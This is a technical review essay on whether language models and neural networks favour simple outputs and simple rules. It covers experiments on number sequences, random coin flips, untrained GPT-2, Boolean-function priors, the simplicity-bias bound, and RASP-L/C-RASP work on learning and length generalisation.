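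One control is to compare sequences of different complexity whose terms have the same number of digits. In the table, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 1, 0, 1, 0 both consist of single digits, but the first formula has one operator and the second has five. The constant 3 needs two operators. If restricted complexity explained the probabilities, GPT-3 should give a row of 4s a clearly higher probability than a row of 3s, which seems unlikely. Comparing the alternating sequence with i⁴ would be an even better test, because the alternating sequence has a longer formula but smaller numbers.

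### Familiar sequences

Even when sequences are matched for number of digits, familiarity could still affect their probability. The squares 0, 1, 4, 9 and the sequence 0, 3, 8, 15 have nearly the same digit counts, since each term of the second is one less than a square. The formula for the squares has one operator, and the formula for the other sequence has two. If a model gives higher probability to the squares, the reason could be their shorter formula or that they are common in textbooks and computer code. The same goes for the counting numbers and the even numbers. Only six sequences have formulas with exactly one operator, so two or three familiar ones could noticeably raise the average at the simple end of the curve.

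A proper control would match sequences for how often they occur in the training text. Outsiders can't do this for GPT-3 because OpenAI has not published its training data, but they could do it for Pythia, a family of models with public training data. An experimenter would count how often the opening terms of each sequence occur in the data, then compare simple and complex sequences with equal counts. Sequences that never occur in the data would be the most informative.

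Another approach uses unfamiliar symbols. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, gave language models ten random tokens followed by a target token, then ten more random tokens, then the first ten again, so the correct continuation was the target. Such a string is almost certainly absent from any training text, yet a Pythia model with 410 million parameters chose the target 99.3% of the time. A model with 160 million parameters did so 51.8% of the time. *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines* (2023) also reports that language models still solve some problems from ARC, a collection of visual pattern puzzles, when random tokens replace the usual symbols.

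These results make it unlikely that models only continue memorised patterns, but familiarity still matters. Niu and colleagues repeated the copying test with rarer tokens, using a token's place in the tokeniser's list as a stand-in for its frequency. The rarer the tokens, the worse the models did, with a correlation of −0.76 for the largest Pythia model. Copying a rare token requires the same rule as copying a common one, so the length of the rule can't explain the difference.

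Replacing the digits with random tokens would work for constants and repeated blocks, but it would make arithmetic sequences almost impossible to predict, because the model would first have to infer which token stands for each digit. Starting the sequence late keeps the digits intact. From position 37, the squares are 1369, 1444 and 1521, while (2 + i) × i gives 1443, 1520 and 1599. All six numbers have four digits, and both sequences are much less familiar here than at their beginnings. If a model still gave the squares higher probability across many pairs like this, neither number size nor familiarity would be a likely explanation.

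Goldblum and colleagues ran one other test on trained models that largely avoids both problems. They had GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, generate 100,000 sequences of 100 symbols from arbitrary pairs of tokens, and measured each sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that generates it through repetition. They also tested untrained copies. The average complexity was 98.4 for random sequences, 60.8 for sequences from the smallest trained model, and 46.3 for those from the largest.

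This is a large difference, because changing one symbol in a row of 100 identical symbols raises the complexity from 1 to at least 51. An average of 46.3 is possible only if at least 9% of the sequences repeat a block of 50 or fewer symbols without error. The evidence that trained models favour plain repetition is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they favour short arithmetic formulas.

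### Asking for random coin flips

In other experiments, researchers asked models for random output and checked whether it was simpler than it should have been. Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, asked several OpenAI models to simulate flips of a coin with a stated probability of tails. They collected 200 sequences from each model at each of 13 probabilities from 5% to 95%, and kept the first 50 flips of each sequence. For comparison, they simulated random flips with the same average as the model's output.

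They measured the complexity of each model's output in three ways: its size after gzip compression, the number of different short sequences within it, and the average number of edits needed to turn one output into another. On all three measures, the output of GPT-4 and text-davinci-003 (a version of GPT-3.5) was less complex than the simulated coin's. But ChatGPT's (gpt-3.5-turbo) output was more complex than the coin's on the second and third measures.

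Bigelow and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT may have avoided repetition to look random, as a person might, and so produced more varied sequences than a real coin would. Its output was also erratic, and when the prompt asked for mostly tails, most of its sequences ended up repeating "Tails".

The three measures mainly detect repetition across outputs. If a model printed the same irregular sequence 200 times, its output would score as very simple even if no short program could generate that sequence. So the study shows that most of the models reused material across outputs, which is weaker than showing that they preferred sequences with short descriptions.

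The models' departures from randomness also fit poorly with a general preference for simplicity. Like people, text-davinci-003 avoided long runs of heads or tails. Bigelow and colleagues could partly reproduce its behaviour with a small model that pulls the average of the last five flips back towards the stated probability. When they asked for exactly 50% tails, the output mostly alternated between heads and tails.

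*Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (Van Koevering and Kleinberg, 2024) found the same tendency in GPT-4, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and others. Eight flips of a fair coin contain 3.5 changes between heads and tails on average, but most of the models produced about five, even at settings that make their output more varied. They almost never produced three heads in a row. In the language of repeated blocks, eight heads in a row is the simplest possible sequence, with complexity 1, while strict alternation has complexity 2. The models avoided the simplest sequences and overproduced slightly more complex ones, presumably because long runs don't look random. Since the prompt asked for randomness, the result shows that an instruction can override a preference for simplicity, but it doesn't refute such a preference in other settings.

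Familiarity with coin-flip sequences doesn't explain the alternation. Van Koevering and Kleinberg searched 500,000 documents each from Wikipedia and C4, a large collection of web text, and found no sequence of ten or more flips. In the strings of H and T that do occur in training text, mostly fragments of code, an H follows another H 62% to 81% of the time, which is the opposite of alternation.

Formatting had a large effect. Llama 3 switched between heads and tails 65% of the time when it put spaces between the letters, but only 38% when it wrote them without separators. The GPT-3 experiment used a single format, so its results may also depend on formatting.

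Newer models still choose random numbers unevenly in some tasks. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) asked for random whole numbers from −10 to 10, and most models overused 3, 7 and their negatives. Simplicity bias is hard to use as an explanation, since 7 doesn't seem to have a shorter description than 0 or 1. When the task was to choose a random four-digit PIN, most models' choices were close to uniform. Both tasks asked for single choices, so they don't test whether models favour simple sequences.

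### Forecasting and later tests

No one appears to have published a repeat of the GPT-3 curve using language models from 2025 or 2026. Researchers have compared 2026 models with averages over short programs, but that is a different measurement. Limited access to model probabilities may be part of the reason. Gruver and colleagues could not get the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to complete sequences because OpenAI's interface didn't allow it. Researchers can get these probabilities from models whose weights are public.

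Gruver and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind the GPT-3 experiment, had GPT-3 and Llama 2 forecast measurements such as monthly passenger numbers by continuing them as strings of digits. With no training on the data in question, the models often matched or beat specialised forecasting methods. Gruver and colleagues argue that a simplicity bias explains this success, because the models prefer continuations that follow from simple rules and many real series consist of trends and repeated cycles.

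Their direct evidence is a single artificial example. They generated data from x + cos(x) with random noise and used a search program to fit formulas of various lengths to the first 70% of the points. GPT-3 gave the highest probability to formulas that balanced a good fit with few symbols. Very short formulas did badly because they didn't fit the data. This looks like a sensible trade-off, but one function isn't enough to establish a general rule.

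Good forecasts are weak evidence for the bias because other things also affect them. GPT-4 forecast worse than GPT-3, and the chat versions of Llama 2 tended to do worse than the originals. Gruver and colleagues attribute GPT-4's result to the way it splits numbers into tokens and probably also to its training on human feedback, which can distort a model's confidence. Adding spaces between digits helped GPT-3 but hurt Llama 2. *From Tokenizer Bias to Backbone Capability* (2025) warns that forecasting tests with few or no training examples can misrepresent what the underlying language model can do.

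The closest later test uses Chronos, a family of forecasting models with a language model's architecture, trained on time series instead of text. In *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, each series begins with a straight line or a single wave. The simple continuation extends this pattern, and the complex one adds further waves. The researchers measure the added complexity by the bits needed to specify each extra wave's frequency, height and timing. They put both continuations on the same scale and keep the overall strength of the added waves roughly constant, which avoids much of the number-size problem.

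When the two continuations were equally complex, the models chose each half the time by design. As the gap in complexity grew, they chose the simpler one more often, and the largest model did so more consistently than the smaller ones. Part of this trend comes from the set-up. At the largest gaps, the researchers made the complex continuation break sharply with what came before so that every model would reject it. The simple continuation also always continues the existing pattern, so a model that merely favored continuing the pattern would make the same choices.

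## Do untrained models already produce simple outputs?

The trained GPT-2 models repeated themselves far more than expected by chance. They may have learned this from their training text, which contains a lot of repetition, or their architecture may favour repetition even before training. Testing untrained copies can help distinguish between these explanations. An untrained model has random weights, so any tendency in its outputs must come from the architecture or from how the experimenter draws the weights.

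The experimenter draws random weights, records the network's output, and repeats this many times with new weights. The fraction of draws that produce each output is an estimate of its probability before training.

### From weights to functions

Many different weight settings make a network compute the same function. If more settings lead to one function than to another, an untrained network with randomly drawn weights will compute the first function more often. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) study this map from weights to functions in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*.

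The perceptron, one of the simplest neural networks, is small enough to work through by hand. This version has two inputs, each 0 or 1. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero. Suppose the first weight is the larger of the two, ignoring signs. If each sign is equally likely to be plus or minus, there are four equally likely cases:

| Sign of first weight | Sign of second weight | Inputs that give 1 | Function |
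|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | 01, 10, 11 | first or second |
| + | − | 10, 11 | first |
| − | + | 01 | second and not first |
| − | − | none | always 0 |

If the second weight is larger, the top and bottom rows stay the same, but the middle rows become "first and not second" and "second". If each weight is equally likely to be larger, "always 0" and "first or second" each have probability 1/4, and the four middle-row functions have probability 1/8 each. The other ten of the 16 possible functions never appear.

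Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, proved a general version of this result. Let t be the number of inputs for which a perceptron with n inputs outputs 1. If flipping the sign of any weight leaves its probability unchanged, then

P(t) = 2^(−n) for every t from 0 to 2^n − 1.

With seven inputs, each value of t has probability 1/128. Only one function, "always 0", has t = 0, so it gets the whole 1/128. Seven functions share the 1/128 for t = 1, and far more functions share the 1/128 for each middle value. If all 2^128 functions of seven inputs were equally likely, "always 0" would have a probability of about 3 × 10^(−39).

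A function that outputs 1 for only a few inputs, or 0 for only a few, has a fairly short formula, because the formula can just list those inputs. The perceptron's bias toward lopsided functions is therefore also a bias toward simple ones. But lopsidedness is a crude measure of simplicity. The function "first", for example, is one of the simplest functions, yet it outputs 1 for exactly half of all inputs.

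### GPT-2 before training

Goldblum and colleagues applied the same method to GPT-2. They generated a million sequences of ten symbols, again from arbitrary pairs of tokens, and drew new random weights for each sequence. They measured complexity in the language of repeated blocks.

Simple strings are rare in this language. Only 52 of the 1,024, about 5%, have a complexity of 5 or less. Fair coin flips would produce each string about 977 times in a million. Untrained GPT-2 produced the simple strings more often than the complex ones, and Goldblum and colleagues say the probability falls exponentially with complexity.

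They also used the untrained models to predict the next symbol. Averaged over all possible strings, any such predictor is right exactly half the time, because each prefix can be followed by either of two symbols and a guess is right for one of them. The untrained models did better than that on simple strings, so they must have done worse on some others.

Their comparison of trained models with random strings, using 100,000 sequences of 100 symbols from each source, also included untrained models:

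| Source | Mean complexity | Drop from uniform | Drop in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random strings | 98.36 | | |
| Untrained Base | 98.00 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Untrained Medium | 97.99 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Untrained Large | 98.00 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Trained Base | 60.81 | 37.55 | 1.14 |
| Trained Medium | 48.41 | 49.95 | 1.45 |
| Trained Large | 46.34 | 52.02 | 1.53 |

The last column is derived from the t-statistics that Goldblum and colleagues report. A t-statistic is a difference divided by its standard error, so it grows with the size of the sample. The t-statistics for the untrained models are about −40, which rules out chance, but the effect is tiny and is this clear only because the sample is very large. For each model size, the drop before training is less than 1% of the drop after training, so nearly all of the measured preference at this length comes from training.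 Model size makes a visible difference only after training.

The measure may miss part of untrained models' preference for simple strings. It defines a string's complexity as its length minus the length of the longest ending that matches its beginning. For strings of 100 symbols, that matching part averages 1.64 symbols in uniform random strings and about 2 in untrained GPT-2's strings. A model could use one symbol much more than the other, or often repeat the previous symbol, and the measure would hardly change unless the repetition ran through the whole string. Exact repetition is much more likely over ten symbols than over 100, so the first test can detect a weaker preference.

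### A favourite token

Some of the preference for simple strings may arise because the random weights make one of the two tokens slightly more likely. If a model chose each token independently and picked one of them 60% of the time, the two constant strings of length ten would make up about 0.6% of the output, compared with 0.2% if both tokens were equally likely. Strictly alternating strings would become slightly rarer, although their complexity is only 2. An experimenter could test whether untrained GPT-2 favors simple strings beyond this effect by comparing simple and complex strings that all contain five of each token.

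Untrained transformers predict some tokens more often than others. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, fed random token sequences to untrained models and recorded the most likely next token each time. In a GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion parameters and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single token was the most likely for up to 10.2% of the sequences. Different random weights led to a different token being predicted most often.

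Li and colleagues trace this to the activation function, the simple curve that a network applies to its internal values between layers. GPT-2 uses GELU, which lets positive values through and flattens most negative ones. Its outputs therefore have a positive average whatever the input, which pushes the internal representations of unrelated sequences in the same direction. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones. In a simplified network with ReLU, a similar curve that sets all negative values to zero, the representations of two random inputs have an expected similarity of 1/π, or about 0.32, after one layer, and this approaches 1 as layers are added. With tanh, which treats positive and negative values symmetrically, it stays at 0. Attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions, strengthened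 the effect by averaging out the differences between tokens, but didn't cause it alone.

The strength of the preference varies a lot between architectures. In a small LLaMA-2-style model, the token that ranked first most often did so for at most 0.09% of sequences, compared with 2.6% to 6.75% in a GPT-2-style model of similar size. Chance alone would produce about 0.04% or 0.05%. Results from untrained GPT-2 may therefore not apply to newer architectures.

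### The simplicity-bias bound

A more general argument predicts that many systems with random inputs will favour simple outputs. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, propose the bound

P(x) ≤ 2^(−a·K̃(x) − b).

Here P(x) is the probability that a random input produces the output x, and K̃(x) is a computable estimate of the Kolmogorov complexity of x, usually from a Lempel–Ziv method. The constants a and b depend on the system and the estimate, but not on x. The constant a is positive and determines how fast the upper bound falls as complexity rises. It is roughly the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible outputs, divided by the largest complexity among them. The default value of b is 0. For a neural network, the random input is the set of weights and the output is the function or sequence that the network produces.

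Anyone who knows the system can run it on every input and work out the probability of every output. A standard code then gives an output of probability P a codeword of about log₂(1/P) + 1 bits, so an output that appears once in 1,000 draws gets about 11 bits. That codeword and a description of the system are enough to reconstruct the output. If the system has a short description, every common output therefore has a short description too, which means a complex output can't be common.

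The argument doesn't work in reverse, because a simple output can still be rare. The coding theorem's lower bound on probability holds because a universal machine can run any program. The shortest program for x is therefore one of its possible inputs, and it occurs with probability 2^(−K(x)). An ordinary system accepts only its own kind of input, and few or none of those inputs may produce a particular simple output. For example, no pair of weights makes the two-input perceptron compute the function "first and second", although that function has a very short formula.

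Many simple outputs fall far below the bound for this reason, but most random draws land fairly close to it. *Generic predictions of output probability* offers an explanation.

That paper shows that the outputs far below the bound come from unusually simple inputs. Most inputs are complex, so these outputs can't add up to much of the total probability.

The bound also applies only when the system itself is simple. Dingle, Camargo and Louis tested a system that multiplies a string of 32 bits by a fixed table of random +1s and −1s and then turns each result into a 0 or a 1. Over half of its inputs mapped to fewer than 0.1% of its outputs, but the common outputs were no simpler than the rare ones. The random table takes many bits to describe, and it largely determines which outputs are common. When the researchers used a table with a simple repeating pattern, simple outputs became the common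 ones.

The code for an untrained transformer is short, and Goldblum and colleagues drew new weights for every sequence, so their experiment fits the bound's conditions reasonably well. A trained model with fixed weights is more like the random table, because its weights contain a lot of information, so the bound gives little reason to expect simple outputs from it.

### Measurements on Boolean functions

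Valle Pérez and colleagues tested the prediction on a network with seven true-or-false inputs, two layers of 40 units and one output. They listed the network's answers to all 128 possible input combinations as a string of 128 bits and estimated the string's complexity with a Lempel–Ziv method.

Valle Pérez and colleagues drew up to ten billion sets of weights. Some functions appeared many times, though if all 2^128 functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice would be less than one in a billion billion. Their fitted curve gives the most common function a probability of about 1%. All the common functions had low Lempel–Ziv complexity. They also tended to have short Boolean formulas, so the result doesn't depend on a compression method alone. The researchers estimate that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but most of that range is an extrapolation, since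 ten billion draws can cover only about ten.

A bias toward simple functions doesn't guarantee that a random network will compute one, because complex functions are far more numerous. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, show this with tanh networks, whose bias weakens as the random weights get larger. With small weights, the probability of each function fell with complexity roughly as fast as the number of functions grew, so low and high complexities were about equally common. With weights eight times as large, each of the simplest functions was still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but would appear only about once in 30 trillion draws, and nearly every network computed a complex function. In ReLU networks, the bias stayed almost the same at every weight size.

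### The effect of architecture

Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Neural Redshift* that each architecture favours a certain level of complexity, and that this level happens to be low for popular architectures but not for neural networks in general. They drew random weights for many small networks with two numerical inputs, plotted each network's output as a greyscale image, and measured how quickly the image varied and how well it compressed.

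ReLU networks produced smooth, simple images at every depth and weight size. Networks with tanh or sine activations produced more complex images when they were deeper or had larger weights. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, lowered the complexity. Layer normalisation, which rescales internal values to a standard range, removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying internal values together raised the complexity. The number of units per layer had no effect. A network built from sine waves with no preference for low frequencies produced images that looked like white noise when its weights were random.

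Some parts of a transformer favor simpler outputs and others favor more complex ones, so Teney and colleagues also tested untrained GPT-2 models. They gave each model one random token, generated 100 more, and averaged the Lempel–Ziv complexity of 1,000 such sequences. The standard model produced fairly simple sequences. Replacing GELU with ReLU made them simpler, while replacing it with tanh or sine made them more complex, as in the small networks.

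These sequences can't be compared directly with those of Goldblum and colleagues, because Teney and colleagues always took the most likely next token instead of sampling. If a model gives the same token even a slightly higher probability than the rest at every step, this method outputs that token 100 times, whereas sampling would rarely repeat it. The experiment is good evidence that architecture changes the complexity of the output, but it probably makes an untrained model's ordinary output look simpler than it is.

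### Sensitivity in transformers

Other work on transformers measures simplicity by sensitivity, which is how often changing one bit of the input changes the output. For a random Boolean function, this happens about half the time. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) compared untrained transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one step at a time. Most of their inputs were 20 bits long. When they drew weights evenly from a wide range, transformers were far less sensitive than LSTMs. With the smaller starting weights usual in practice, both were insensitive and the gap was smaller.

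Low sensitivity and a short description often occur together, but not always. Parity, which outputs whether the number of 1s is even, takes one line of code, yet changing any bit changes its output.

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, proved a result that separates the two ideas more sharply. It applies to transformers of fixed size that must give clear answers, by a fixed margin, for inputs of every length. With probability 1, a randomly initialised transformer of this kind has many strings, once inputs are long enough, on which flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. Parity and the function that returns the first bit have no such strings, because flipping the first bit always changes their output. Random weights therefore have probability zero of producing either function at all lengths.

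The theorem doesn't rule out majority, whose output depends on whether there are more 1s than 0s. Flipping a single bit can't change the output unless the counts are nearly tied. Kövér and colleagues also found that transformers reliably learn majority in training.

This theorem is about long inputs. It requires at least N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5) insensitive strings among the inputs of length N, where D is the transformer's width and L is its number of layers. For the smallest GPT-2 (D = 768, L = 12), the exponent is about 27, and N^27 exceeds the total number of strings until N passes 200. The theorem therefore can't explain GPT-2's behaviour on strings of 10 or 100 symbols.

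A transformer's initial preference can differ greatly from a preference for short programs. Returning the first bit is about as simple as a program can be, while computing the majority bit requires counting and comparing. However, random weights rule out the first-bit function and not majority. The simplicity-bias bound allows this because it only limits how common complex functions can be.

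## Are tasks with shorter programs easier to learn in training?

An untrained network's biases aren't enough to predict how fast it will learn a given rule. Testing whether networks learn simpler rules faster requires training them on many tasks of known complexity and comparing their progress. The results depend on the language used to measure complexity, because a task that takes one line of Python may be difficult for a transformer. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) introduced RASP-L to address this problem.

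### A language built around transformers

Some RASP-L operations work on one element at a time. For example, tok_map applies the same change to every element of a list, so adding 1 turns 0, 1, 1 into 1, 2, 2. Other operations work like attention. For instance, select compares each position with itself and all earlier positions and marks the ones that pass a test, while kqv does the same and then reduces the marked values to their mean, maximum or minimum.

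A single call to kqv can sort a list:

`kqv(x, x, x, gt, reduction='min')`

At each step, the network marks every number in the text so far that is greater than the current one and returns the smallest of these. Suppose the numbers to sort are 4, 12, 3 and 7, and the network has already written 3 and 4. The numbers greater than 4 are 12 and 7, so the next output is 7.

RASP-L has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. It also forbids most arithmetic on positions. A program can compare two positions or shift a position by one, but it can't find the middle of a list by halving its length. Copying a list with repeated elements is easy in Python, but it requires exact position arithmetic, and Zhou and colleagues found no simple RASP-L program for it.

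Each line of RASP-L fits into at most one transformer layer, so a transformer can easily represent a short program. The hypothesis is that short programs are also easy to learn. Its strongest form, which Zhou and colleagues call a toy model, is that a transformer tends to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits its training data.

### Hong's experiment

In a 2025 thesis at the University of Washington, Hong tested whether a task's depth in RASP-L predicts its difficulty. Of the 1,382 distinct functions from Hong's search, 23 have a depth of 1 to 3, 51 have depth 4, 462 have depth 5, 182 have depth 6 and 664 have depth 7. Hong removed tasks with repetitive outputs, since a network could do well on them by guessing the most common answer, and then kept up to 30 tasks at each depth, choosing those with the most varied outputs. This left 137 tasks.

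Hong trained a new six-layer transformer on each task, with 10,000 sequences of 21 to 30 symbols and the same settings every time. The measure of difficulty was the accumulated loss,

C(T) = L₁(T) + L₂(T) + … + L_N(T),

where the terms are the losses on task T over the course of training. A network that learns quickly has a low loss for most of the run, so its total is small.

If shorter programs were easier to learn, the total should have risen with depth, but Hong found no such relationship. Width, the number of arguments in an expression, showed no clear relationship with difficulty either. The type of operation did seem to matter. The 125 tasks that used select or kqv had an average total of 2.83, compared with 1.83 for the 12 tasks that used neither (p = 0.003). Hong concludes that the difficulty of particular operations may matter more than the length of the program.

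The null result for depth is weaker evidence than it looks, mainly because the range of complexity was narrow. Depths above 3 exist only because Hong replaced kqv with simpler operations, so even a program of depth 7 is short. Hong also judged the relationship from box plots, without computing a correlation or a confidence interval, so it's unclear how large an effect the data could rule out.

The tasks may also have been too easy. Hong raises this possibility and reports near-perfect accuracy on all of them. Accumulated loss can still show differences in learning speed when every network succeeds, but the totals are very small. Guessing between two equally likely symbols gives a loss of about 0.69 nats, so a total of 2.83 equals only about four measurements at that level. The sum therefore probably covers occasional checks rather than all 30,000 training steps. If so, most of the learning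 happened within the first few checks, and smaller differences in speed would be hard to see.

The filter for varied outputs is a lesser concern. Taking at most 30 tasks from each depth allowed a maximum of 143, and Hong kept 137, so the filter removed at most six of the 23 shallowest tasks. However, only six functions have a depth of 1 or 2, so losing even a few of them would weaken the comparison among the simplest tasks. At depth 7, Hong chose the 30 most varied of 664 tasks, which would tend to make the deep tasks harder and exaggerate any effect of depth.

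The gap between 1.83 and 2.83 may partly reflect depth rather than selection. Only kqv gains depth when it is replaced, so the 12 easier tasks, which don't use selection, can't be deeper than 3. Twelve tasks are too few to separate the two explanations. Some selection tasks may also have been harder because Hong's version of select lets a position attend to later positions, which a decoder-only transformer can't do.

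The experiment is decent evidence against a strong effect of depth among very short programs, but it provides little evidence about the difference between short and long programs.

### The order in which a transformer learns two rules

In other experiments, networks do learn simpler rules first. In *Neural Networks Track the Logical Complexity of Boolean Concepts*, Carcassi and Szymanik (2022) trained neural networks on true-or-false concepts and found that concepts with longer minimal formulas were generally harder to learn, as Feldman had found with people.

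Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, watched a transformer learn the language aⁿbⁿ, which consists of strings such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. A string belongs to the language if it obeys two rules: all the a's come before all the b's, and there are equally many of each. The researchers tracked the probability the network gave each eight-letter string. The probabilities were roughly equal at first, then shifted towards strings with the letters in the right order, whether or not the numbers of a's and b's matched. Later, the network concentrated probability on aaaabbbb, the only eight-letter string that obeys both rules.

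Mészáros and colleagues take this as a sign of simplicity bias, arguing informally that the order rule has lower Kolmogorov complexity. They didn't compute the complexity of either rule, and the result could also be explained by how much each rule reduces the loss. Of the 256 strings of eight letters, nine obey the order rule and 70 obey the equal-numbers rule. A network that spreads its probability evenly over all 256 has a log-loss of 8 bits on aaaabbbb. Learning only the order rule would reduce this to 3.2 bits, compared with 6.1 for the equal-numbers rule. A learner that made the largest improvement first would therefore start with the order rule, even if the two rules had programs of the same length.

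Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, analyse a case where the size of the improvement clearly sets the order. They study a simplified attention model that learns to predict a number from several inputs. The inputs vary more in some directions than in others, and the model learns these directions one at a time, starting with the strongest. Early in learning, the weight v for a direction of strength λ grows according to

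τ dv/dt = λ²v²,

where τ is a constant. From the same starting weight, the time needed is proportional to 1/λ², so the model learns a direction twice as strong in about a quarter of the time. Gangavarapu and colleagues call this simplicity bias as well, but a weak direction takes no longer a program to describe than a strong one. They also mention work by Rende and colleagues (2024), in which transformers learned interactions among a few tokens before interactions among many. That is closer to a difference in complexity.

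### Sensitivity and parity

For a Boolean function f and a single input x, sensitivity is

s(f, x) = number of positions i for which f(x) ≠ f(x with bit i flipped).

Averaging this over all inputs and dividing by the number of bits gives a value between 0 and 1.

| Function of 20 bits | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Are all the bits 1? | 0.000002 |
| The first bit | 0.05 |
| Parity of three chosen bits | 0.15 |
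| A typical random function | about 0.5 |
| Parity of all 20 bits | 1 |

Bhattamishra and colleagues found that untrained transformers were less sensitive than untrained LSTMs. They also trained both kinds of network on sparse functions, which depend on only a few of the input bits. The transformers generalised almost perfectly, even when some training labels were wrong, while the LSTMs overfitted. Sparse functions have both low sensitivity and short descriptions, so this result is consistent with a bias towards either kind of simplicity.

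Parity separates the two measures because it has a one-line program but the highest possible sensitivity. Transformers learn it badly. Zhou and colleagues found that a transformer couldn't even fit the training data when it had to give the answer directly. Mészáros and colleagues trained networks on strings that start with b and contain an even number of a's. When completing such strings, LSTMs got the parity right 93% of the time and transformers 39%, where chance is 50%. The transformers' results varied widely between runs.

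The LSTM's success shows that parity isn't hard for every learner. A network that reads one symbol at a time only has to remember whether the count so far is even or odd. A transformer processes all the symbols in parallel through a fixed number of layers, so it has no natural way to keep a running count. Parity is therefore a counterexample to the idea that tasks with short programs in an ordinary language are easy for transformers. It doesn't contradict the same idea about RASP-L programs, because nobody has found a short one for parity.

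A task may be hard to learn even when a short program in the right language solves it. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a large transformer with random weights mixes many computations together, and may not find a short RASP program just because one exists. Its theory also predicts that some ordinary transformers can learn the parity of all the bits, but not the parity of a subset. Parity is difficult partly because partial solutions don't help. A network that has found nine of the ten bits that determine the output still guesses right only half the time, so the training signal gives it little guidance towards the tenth.

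### Generalising to longer inputs

RASP-L is best known as a way to predict length generalisation, which means solving longer problems than any in the training data. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a transformer is likely to generalise this way when a simple RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data are varied enough to rule out shorter programs that work only on the training lengths.

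They compared four tasks for which they could write simple programs with three for which they couldn't. The simple tasks were counting from one number to another, finding the most frequent symbol, copying a list without repeats, and sorting. Transformers generalised well to longer inputs on all four. For instance, those trained on counting sequences of up to 60 numbers were nearly perfect on sequences of 150. The transformers failed on the other three tasks, which were addition, parity and copying with repeats. For addition and parity, they did no better than chance on inputs only five symbols longer than those in training.

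One weakness of this comparison is that failing to write a short program doesn't prove that none exists. Zhou and colleagues got better evidence by changing the format of tasks so that they had shorter programs. For parity, they had the network write, after each 1, whether the count so far was even or odd, so that each step needed only the previous one. Every network trained on inputs of up to 40 bits generalised perfectly to 50 bits. For addition, they labelled the digits by position and reversed the answer, so that the network wrote the last digit first and could work out each carry from the digit before it. Most networks trained on numbers of more than 40 digits could then add 50-digit numbers with long chains of carries. Networks that wrote the answer in the usual order couldn't, although some succeeded when the training data included more long carries.

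The same changes affected learning speed. Networks learned reversed addition sooner than ordinary addition. They also learned the step-by-step format for parity sooner than a format that began with the last digit of the sum, even though the step-by-step answers were much longer. Adding intermediate steps that made the most-frequent-symbol task harder to program in RASP-L slowed learning.

These findings are compatible with Hong's. Zhou and colleagues compared tasks that had short programs with tasks that had much longer programs or no known program, while all of Hong's tasks had programs of at most three nested calls. Program length may affect how easily tasks are learned over the wider range but make no visible difference among very short programs. However, Zhou and colleagues tested only a few tasks, which they chose by hand.

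The conjecture can also be tested against other measures of simplicity. Zhou and colleagues trained a transformer to report whether all 20 bits of an input were 1, but the last five bits were always 1 in training. A rule that ignores those five bits fits the training data equally well, and a learner that prefers polynomials of the lowest degree should learn that rule. In RASP-L, however, checking every bit takes one line, and ignoring the last five would make the program longer. In the test, the transformer checked all 20 bits and was right every time.

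### What C-RASP proved and corrected

RASP-L has no complete formal definition, so it's hard to prove that a task has no RASP-L program. Later work mostly uses C-RASP, a language whose formulas can test the current symbol, count the positions so far where another formula holds, and compare such counts. For example, the formula #[a] > #[b] is true when a string contains more a's than b's.

The two rules of aⁿbⁿ show how much the choice of language can matter. In C-RASP, the equal-numbers rule is #[a] = #[b]. The order rule needs one count inside another:

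#[a and #[b] ≥ 1] = 0,

which means that no a has a b before it. Without nesting, a formula can use only the total counts and the last symbol, and these are the same for aabb and abab. The transformer therefore learned the rule with the longer C-RASP formula first.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) formalised and proved part of the RASP-L conjecture in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. Their idealised learner is given a function's outputs on all inputs up to length n/2. Among the transformers that match those outputs, it picks one that nearly minimises a penalty on layers, attention heads, numerical precision and the size of the weights. If a single transformer-like algorithm with limited use of position can compute the function at all lengths, then for large enough n the chosen transformer is correct on inputs up to length n. Tasks with C-RASP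 programs meet this condition.

The penalty amounts to a simplicity bias, so the theorem assumes this preference and doesn't show that ordinary training has it. Huang and colleagues do argue that standard starting weights have an effect similar to one part of the penalty. Experiments also support the theorem's prediction. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) gives an efficient test of whether a regular language (one that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise) has a C-RASP formula. Transformers generalised reliably to longer inputs on languages with a formula, but their accuracy collapsed beyond the training length on languages without one.

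A guarantee that holds only for "large enough" n may be useless in practice. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that, for C-RASP in general, the length of training examples needed grows faster than any computable function of program size, so no formula can give that length. The paper also gives an exponential bound for a restricted version of C-RASP that can add counts but not subtract them.

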